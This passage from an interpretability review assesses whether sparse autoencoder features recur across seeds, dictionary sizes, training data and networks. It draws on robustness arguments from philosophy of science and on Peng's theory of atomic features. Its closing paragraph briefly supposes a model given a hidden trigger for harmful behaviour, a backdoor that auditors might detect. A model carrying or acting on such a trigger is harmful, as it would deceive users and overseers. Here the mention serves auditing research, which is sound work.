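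The layer error is also faster to compute than the output test. At DINOv2 layer 6, it added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with about 1.08 seconds for the output test. But it can miss a real difference in how two features affect the output. On images not used to select it, one pair had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45. The two features added nearly the same vectors, but later layers amplified the difference between them.

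### Could several features do the work of one?

A feature might fail because the second SAE splits it into several. Li tested this by replacing the match with up to eight features chosen one at a time, and then with a weighted sum of all of that SAE's features. The weighted sum raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 at DINOv2 layer 6, and from 1,790 to 1,852 at layer 11. Simple splitting therefore explains few of the failures.

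The result doesn't rule out shared subspaces. In the earlier example, two runs each have three features in the same plane. Rebuilding what one of the first run's features adds requires weighting the second run's features differently for different inputs, but Li's weighted sum keeps its weights fixed. Removing all three features would have the same effect in both runs, so removing whole groups would be a fairer test for such features.

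### Does function recur when features do not?

In the reverse case, two runs would learn different features that do the same job. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) claim in *PHYSSAE* to have found this in physics-informed neural networks, small networks trained to satisfy a differential equation. They trained three networks for each of six equations, and three SAEs on each network.

The SAEs on the same network agreed poorly, with a mean matched cosine of 0.35 and only 1.5% of features having a match above 0.7. With 512 features in 128 dimensions, the best match among random directions would typically be about 0.25, so most of this agreement could be due to chance.

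The researchers then chose the feature that best tracked a physical quantity, such as the position of a moving wave, and removed it. They measured the smallest share of the space-time domain that contained 80% of the resulting change. They describe this causal localisation as stable and conclude that it is a property of the network's representation rather than of any particular SAE.

But the low cosine comes from changing the SAE's seed on a fixed network, while the claim of stable localisation concerns different seeds of the *network*. The published algorithm calculates localisation from the first SAE only. The evidence for stability is also unclear. Patil and colleagues give a spread of less than 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table they cite has spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which probably also include differences between physical quantities.

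There is a deeper problem with treating localisation as a function. The SAEs were trained on the last hidden layer, and the output is a linear function of that layer. Removing feature $k$ at position $x$ and time $t$ therefore changes the output by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\; W_{out}\,a_k$$

where $W_{out}$ holds the weights of the output layer. The second factor is the same everywhere, so the change is concentrated exactly where the feature is active. Localisation measures the feature's activity, and a sparsity penalty favours features that are active in few places whatever they represent. This probably explains much of why SAE features were more localised than principal components. Compared with other SAE features of similar average strength, the chosen ones were *less* localised for four of the six equations by the paper's own formula, although its text reads the sign the other way.

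A direct test would find the best feature for the same quantity in each of a network's three SAEs and compare, point by point, the changes caused by removing each one. If the changes matched while the decoder cosines stayed low, the same function would have recurred across the SAEs without the same features.

### Similar dictionaries, different features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare the function of whole dictionaries. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 features preserved 98–98.5% of the model's predictive performance after 5 million vectors, and about 99% after 500 million. Scores for predicting concepts and editing facts varied but did not improve steadily with more data.

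The features took much longer to stabilize. Under the strict matching rule, only 2.2% of the BatchTopK features matched the reference after 5 million vectors, 16.9% after 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, the share rose from 28% after 5 million vectors to 47% after 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that features from the smaller and larger datasets converge as both grow, but only if training reaches the optimum and all optimal solutions share the same features. An auditor would want to establish the second condition, but the proof assumes it.

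These comparisons vary the amount of data, not the seed, and the runs may have started from the same weights. Two of the paper's three example pairs of matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started independently. If the runs did share a start, the low figures are more surprising, but the higher ones aren't evidence of agreement between seeds.

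Similar scores also don't show that the individual features have similar effects. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors from different parts, as with the three features in a plane. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with nearly frozen random directions, and these scored well on several of these tests. Good scores for the whole dictionary are therefore weak evidence for any particular feature, while the output test compares features one pair at a time.

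### What an effect on the output adds

The output test can reveal disagreement that the 0.7 threshold misses. In the earlier example, two runs agreed fully by that threshold but were wrong in different ways. The layer errors there range from 0.7 to 2.2, depending on the pair and on which run comes first. The features are active on different inputs, and removing them would probably have different effects.

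A pass is also unlikely to happen by chance, as the controls show, so it is strong evidence that a feature and its effect don't depend on one SAE's starting weights.

A pass is weaker evidence that the network uses the feature as a unit. Removing almost any direction changes the output a little, and Li included features whose removal changed it by as little as 0.01% of its length. A pass means the two changes are similar relative to their own size, so the auditor still has to measure how large they are, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for groups of features in their masking tests on GPT-2.

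Removing comparable features helps to show whether an effect is specific to the features being studied. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine selected features reduced a language model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine random features that were active about as often and as strongly reduced it to 93.6% on average. The researchers had selected features by their activity on the task and noted that some recurred across tasks, but they needed the removal test to show that the features contributed to the model's answers.

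Even a large, specific and repeatable effect can come from a mixed feature. If two runs both learn the feature halfway between "dog" and "labrador", ablating it subtracts the same vector in each run, so the layer error and the output error are both exactly zero. Yet each ablation removes some of "dog" along with "labrador".

The data-scaling study suggests that agreement and mixing can increase together. As the training data grew from 5 to 50 million vectors, the L1 SAEs on Gemma came to share more features with the reference dictionary, and their average absorption score rose by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference dictionary's score was another 0.03 higher.

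A researcher can detect a mixed feature only by removing its parts separately, as Chanin and colleagues did with the feature for "short". They could do this because they already knew which concept to look for.

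## Agreement across dictionary sizes, training data and methods

Runs that differ only in their seeds share a training objective, and a mixed feature can recur in all of them with the same effect on the output. Researchers can make the test harder by changing the dictionary size, the training data or the method, and checking which features still appear. Philosophers have long argued about when agreement between different methods makes a finding more trustworthy.

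### Detection by independent means

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) calls something robust if several independent ways of detecting it give the same result. We believe in the edge of a table partly because we see and feel it in the same place. He proposes examining several independent methods, looking for what stays the same across them, working out the range of conditions over which it does, and explaining where it doesn't.

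Simple probability shows why this works. If each of $m$ independent methods is wrong with probability $p_0$, they are all wrong with probability $p_0^m$. For three methods that are each wrong 10% of the time, that is 0.1%. But suppose the methods also share a cause of error, which misleads all of them at once with probability $q$, and otherwise each is wrong independently with probability $r$. Then

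$$P(\text{all wrong}) = q + (1-q)\,r^m$$

If three methods each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and half of that chance comes from a cause they share, the chance that all three are wrong is about 5%. Adding a hundred more methods would barely reduce it.

The philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes in the early 1980s. Small dense bodies in blood platelets appear in the same arrangement under an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

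Wimsatt warns that methods can look independent when they aren't. His main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that it rarely matters. Then Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm selection between individuals. He went on to find five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, and five contained them all, even though some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection.

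Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, criticized the use of robustness to support conclusions drawn from models. They were responding to the biologist Richard Levins, who had written that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". They objected that agreement between models isn't new data. If all the models are false, their shared conclusion may come from something the models have in common rather than from nature. Bycroft (2010) reports in *Going Outside the Model* that they also thought robustness "lacks proper definition".

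Michael Weisberg's reply, *Robustness Analysis*, defends a more modest use. Comparing models can show that a certain result follows wherever a certain structure is present. For SAEs, agreement between seeds supports the claim that a given objective, dictionary size and dataset lead to a given feature. Rerunning the same SAE on the same activations adds no data that could show whether the network contains that feature.

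### A bacterial structure made by the microscopist

Biologists made a mistake of this kind with the mesosome, a fold in the cell membrane of some bacteria. George Chapman and James Hillier first saw it under an electron microscope in 1953. Other researchers saw it repeatedly, and in the 1960s biologists suggested several functions for it, such as helping to build the wall between dividing cells. By the late 1970s they had concluded that the folds came from chemical fixation, the treatment that preserved the cells for the microscope. In cells frozen quickly instead, the folds were small, rare or absent.

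Philosophers and historians disagree about what exposed the error. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness had been little help, because different preparations gave conflicting results and biologists still had to decide which ones to trust. Sylvia Culp replied in 1994 that robustness had worked, because the results without mesosomes were more robust: they came from a wider range of methods that depended less on shared assumptions. Robert Hudson argued in 1999 that the biologists had judged how reliable each preparation was rather than counting methods, and had rejected the images once they had evidence that fixation could create the folds.

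All three accounts imply that more pictures of cells fixed in the same way would not have settled the question. Retraining an SAE with a new seed is like taking more of those pictures. Culp's account suggests looking for methods with different weaknesses, and Hudson's suggests testing each method where the answer is known, as in the synthetic experiments.

| What differs between runs | Errors it can expose | What the runs still share |
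|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Accidents of one training run | Data, size, sparsity, objective, network |
| Dictionary size or number of active features | Concepts merged or split to fit the budget | Data, objective, network |
| Training texts | Features peculiar to one collection | Size, sparsity, objective, network |
| Type of decomposition | Features that one objective favours | Data and network, often a preference for sparsity |
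| Network | Peculiarities of one network | Often the texts and the type of SAE |

Changing the dictionary size, training data or method is most informative when a specific rival explanation implies that the feature should disappear as a result. For example, if an auditor suspects that a feature merges two concepts because the dictionary is small, they can test this by training a larger dictionary, but not by changing only the random seed.

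### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues have the most developed theory of why features should survive such changes. Their postulate is that a network builds every activation vector from a fixed set of $M$ directions, which they call atoms, with at most $K$ active at a time:

$$h(x) = A\,z(x), \qquad z(x) \geq 0$$

Here $x$ is the input, the columns of $A$ are the atoms, and $z(x)$ holds their strengths. They also assume that $\|Av\| \geq \gamma\|v\|$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This stricter version of the spark condition ensures that the strengths can be recovered from the activation vector.

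The earlier uniqueness theorem compares dictionaries of one size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues let both vary. Suppose that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with strengths varied enough that the codes don't all fall in a few smaller subspaces. Consider a rival dictionary with $m$ features, at most $k$ of them active, which meets the same kind of condition and reproduces every vector exactly. They prove three things about it:

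- It can't use fewer active features than the atoms do, so $k \geq K$.
- If it has fewer features than there are atoms, it must sometimes use at least twice as many at once, so $k \geq 2K$.
- If $m = M$ and $k = K$, it is the atomic dictionary with its features in a different order.

The first result holds because $K$ atoms span $K$ dimensions, and fewer than $K$ rival features can't span them. The proof of the second links each atom to the rival features that rebuild it. If $k$ is below $2K$, every set of atoms is linked to at least as many rival features as there are atoms in the set. By Hall's marriage theorem, each atom can then be matched to a different rival feature, so the rival dictionary can't be smaller.

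Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a person who always sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for the pair. The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes that word plus another meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would work just as well and cover more situations.

Real dictionaries are probably smaller than the set of atoms and never exact, so Peng and colleagues add what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ features, the correct limit $K$ and a nearly optimal loss recovers atom $i$ if

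$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. The proof also requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, and that the strengths of active atoms vary over their whole range.

The guarantee is weak, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If the share of the $i$-th most common atom falls like $1/i^2$, the number of atoms sure to be recovered grows only like $\sqrt{m}$, which is 128 for a dictionary of 16,384 features if we ignore the constant $C$. Following the steps of the proof with 64 active features gives a $C$ above $10^{12{,}000}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any dictionary that researchers train. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of atoms.

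The theory makes three predictions. Many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Large dictionaries should contain both general concepts and the specific ones that fall under them.

### Changing the seed, the sparsity and the size

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts, raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. They counted a feature as persistent if it had a match above 0.7 in every larger dictionary.

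In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of features were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. Matching features by the texts that activate them gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

Three of the Gemini dictionaries allow a direct comparison between a new seed and other changes:

| Features in the dictionary | Active features | Matched after a new seed | Matched at the same size with 128 active | Matched in every larger dictionary |
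|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% (eight dictionaries) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% (five dictionaries) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% (two dictionaries) |

The third and fourth columns each compare one dictionary with one other, so they are the fairest test of whether sparsity matters. In the 512-feature dictionary, 470 features returned with a new seed, but only 389 returned when 128 features could be active. At least 81 features therefore returned with a new seed but not with the new sparsity setting. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, at least 615 features did the same. An auditor who only changed the seed would have accepted all of these as stable, although they depended on a setting the researcher chose.

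The last column is harder to compare with the others because a feature has to pass several tests to count as persistent. At 512 features, a match rate of 91.8% per test would leave 50% after eight independent tests, less than the 59.2% that persisted. Matching the small dictionary against eight reseeded copies of itself would show how much of the loss comes from the change in size.

The table also shows a risk in choosing a dictionary by its agreement between seeds. The smallest dictionary has the highest agreement, but according to the theory it's also the most likely to contain mixtures. Peng and colleagues call these mixtures "molecules", meaning directions that combine several atoms because the dictionary is too small to represent them separately. For example, one feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers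 films, which have separate features in the largest dictionary.

### Changing the training data

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched from one collection to another. For principal components, the share was usually zero and never above 15%. Features that were common in both collections were much more likely to match.

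PCA gives identical results when researchers rerun it on the same data, but it failed this test, so agreement between reruns is weak evidence that its components are real. The SAE features passed the test, although they could have failed it.

The comparison with PCA still favors the SAEs. Many principal components have nearly equal variance, and a small change in the data mixes these components together, so they would match poorly even if the two collections were very similar. The overlap between collections also matters, since one of the five contains the other four and only two of the ten pairs have no texts in common. SAEs trained on Gaussian data with each collection's covariance would be a stricter baseline.

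### General features that disappear and return

Earlier researchers had found that a general feature in a small dictionary often splits into specific ones in a larger dictionary. The theory implies that the general feature should come back when the dictionary is large enough to hold it along with all the specific ones.

Peng and colleagues looked for this in three hierarchies with known categories: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they found the single feature that best detected it and scored that feature on new examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

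The feature for words beginning with "a" was the clearest case of one that returned. In the 512-feature dictionary, it was active on at least 88% of the words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the 2,048-feature dictionary, it still covered "ah" words but was active on only 24% of "ab" words, 34% of "ap" words and 39% of "as" words, because other features responded to those words instead. In the largest dictionary, it was active on at least 93% of the words in every group.

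But the number of active features had increased along with dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues also allowed 128 active features in the smaller dictionaries, the general feature no longer disappeared. A tight sparsity limit therefore seems to explain the loss better than a small dictionary does, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too few active features cause mixing. The result supports the claim that general and specific features can coexist, but it isn't good evidence that a larger dictionary alone restores the general ones.

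This test has an advantage over the other two because its categories came from word lists, a database of cities and a catalogue of species, so they don't share the SAE's biases. Of the three, it comes closest to Wimsatt's independent means of detection.

### The case against canonical units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from similar comparisons, arguing that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of features. The paper calls a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be broken into smaller parts).

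Stitching tests a dictionary's completeness by adding features to it from a larger one. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary was missing information. If it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The experiments used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope. In GPT-2, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 separated these two kinds of features fairly well.

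Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3. On text that activated this feature, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's, which shows that the smaller dictionary was missing something.

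This result isn't evidence against atoms, because the recovery principle also implies that small dictionaries are incomplete. They should hold only the most common atoms.

Evidence against atomicity is a more serious challenge. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary instead of on activation vectors. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model identified the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on the activations.

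However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature could also include a component specific to Einstein. A network might represent him with his own direction plus the directions of general concepts that always accompany him, and an SAE might merge them all into one feature.

### Whether sparsity explains the disagreement

Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty, and illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for each coloured shape. A dictionary with nine features can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own feature, so that only one is active at a time, which the penalty favours.

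Which dictionary is better depends on the limit on active features and on how the strengths vary. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions whose strengths vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. If only one feature may be active, the best compound feature, which points midway between them, leaves an error of 12.5% of the average squared length, compared with 25% for using whichever separate feature is stronger. If two may be active, the separate features leave no error. But if the two strengths were always equal, the compound feature would also be exact, and separate features would help the SAE only with shapes or colours that occurred alone.

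The two groups may therefore have studied different regimes. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44 while the total number of features grew 128-fold. Peng and colleagues would expect molecules in such dictionaries. In their own Gemini dictionaries, the median cosine between features for different word beginnings fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072, where twice as many features could be active. Such a drop should happen if a component shared by the specific features moves into a feature of its own.

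Training a meta-SAE on that largest dictionary would test this explanation. If the dictionary's features are close to atoms, the meta-SAE should find few reusable parts in them. If they still break down as well as the Einstein feature did, defenders of the theory would have to explain why having more active features hadn't separated the parts.

Even then, the theory's theorem about general and specific features assumes that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, and nobody has checked this in a real network. The assumption rules out absorption, because a "dog" feature that subtracted the strength of "labrador" would need a negative strength whenever "labrador" was stronger. If "labrador" is never stronger than "dog", the theorem doesn't apply.

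### Agreement without atoms

An error common to all SAEs could satisfy the first two predictions. One example is the absorbed pair, "dog" and a half-and-half mixture of "dog" and "labrador". With an L1 penalty, this pair already has the lowest possible loss on those inputs, so a larger dictionary can't improve on it. Training on different texts wouldn't remove the mixture either, because labradors are dogs in every collection. The mixed feature would therefore persist across dictionary sizes and datasets, as an atom should.

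Only testing the third prediction could reveal it, because the "dog" feature would not activate on labradors at any dictionary size. Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs, in which a tight limit on the number of active features can favour the same mixture.

Some of the agreement may also come from features for common words. Heap and colleagues found features for particular words even in randomised networks, so such features could recur across training data and dictionary sizes even if the network had learned nothing. Repeating the tests on an untrained embedding model would show how much of the 26–59% comes from these features.

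The theory also doesn't predict how much agreement to expect. Its guaranteed minimum is effectively zero, so it didn't predict the 70% persistence, and a result of 30% would hardly have refuted it. The finding does rule out the view that every feature changes with the dictionary size. It's weaker evidence that the features are atoms rather than some other stable structure, such as clusters of similar texts.

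Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend asking how much any finding depends on how researchers measured it. They also suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. If individual features change from run to run while the subspace they span stays the same, as Gerasimov and colleagues reported, then the subspace may be the better unit. This is similar to Wimsatt's last step, which is to explain failures to agree.

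### Agreement between different networks

Comparing features from different networks also rules out a shared network as the cause of agreement. Researchers then have to pair features by the text that activates them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024), Lan and colleagues paired features this way and compared how they were arranged in each network's space. The arrangements were more similar than expected by chance, especially in middle layers. This is evidence that the networks represent similar relations between concepts, even if some features have no exact counterpart.

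Peng and colleagues matched their largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries feature by feature. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features, or 8%, had a match in the other dictionary with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. The shared features include ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry. The search considered only a limited number of candidates for each feature, so it may have missed some matches.

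Features this specific would be hard to attribute to the starting weights of either SAE or to a quirk of one network. But the two SAEs were of the same type and trained on almost the same texts, which came from datasets that Nvidia had used to fine-tune its model. Two networks can respond to a topic simply because the texts contain it.

Requiring agreement between networks, rather than just between seeds, could also lead an auditor to dismiss a feature that exists in only one network, which may be the most important one to find. If a developer's training had given one model a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, a feature for that trigger could recur with every seed, dictionary size and dataset used to study that model, and have no counterpart in any other model.
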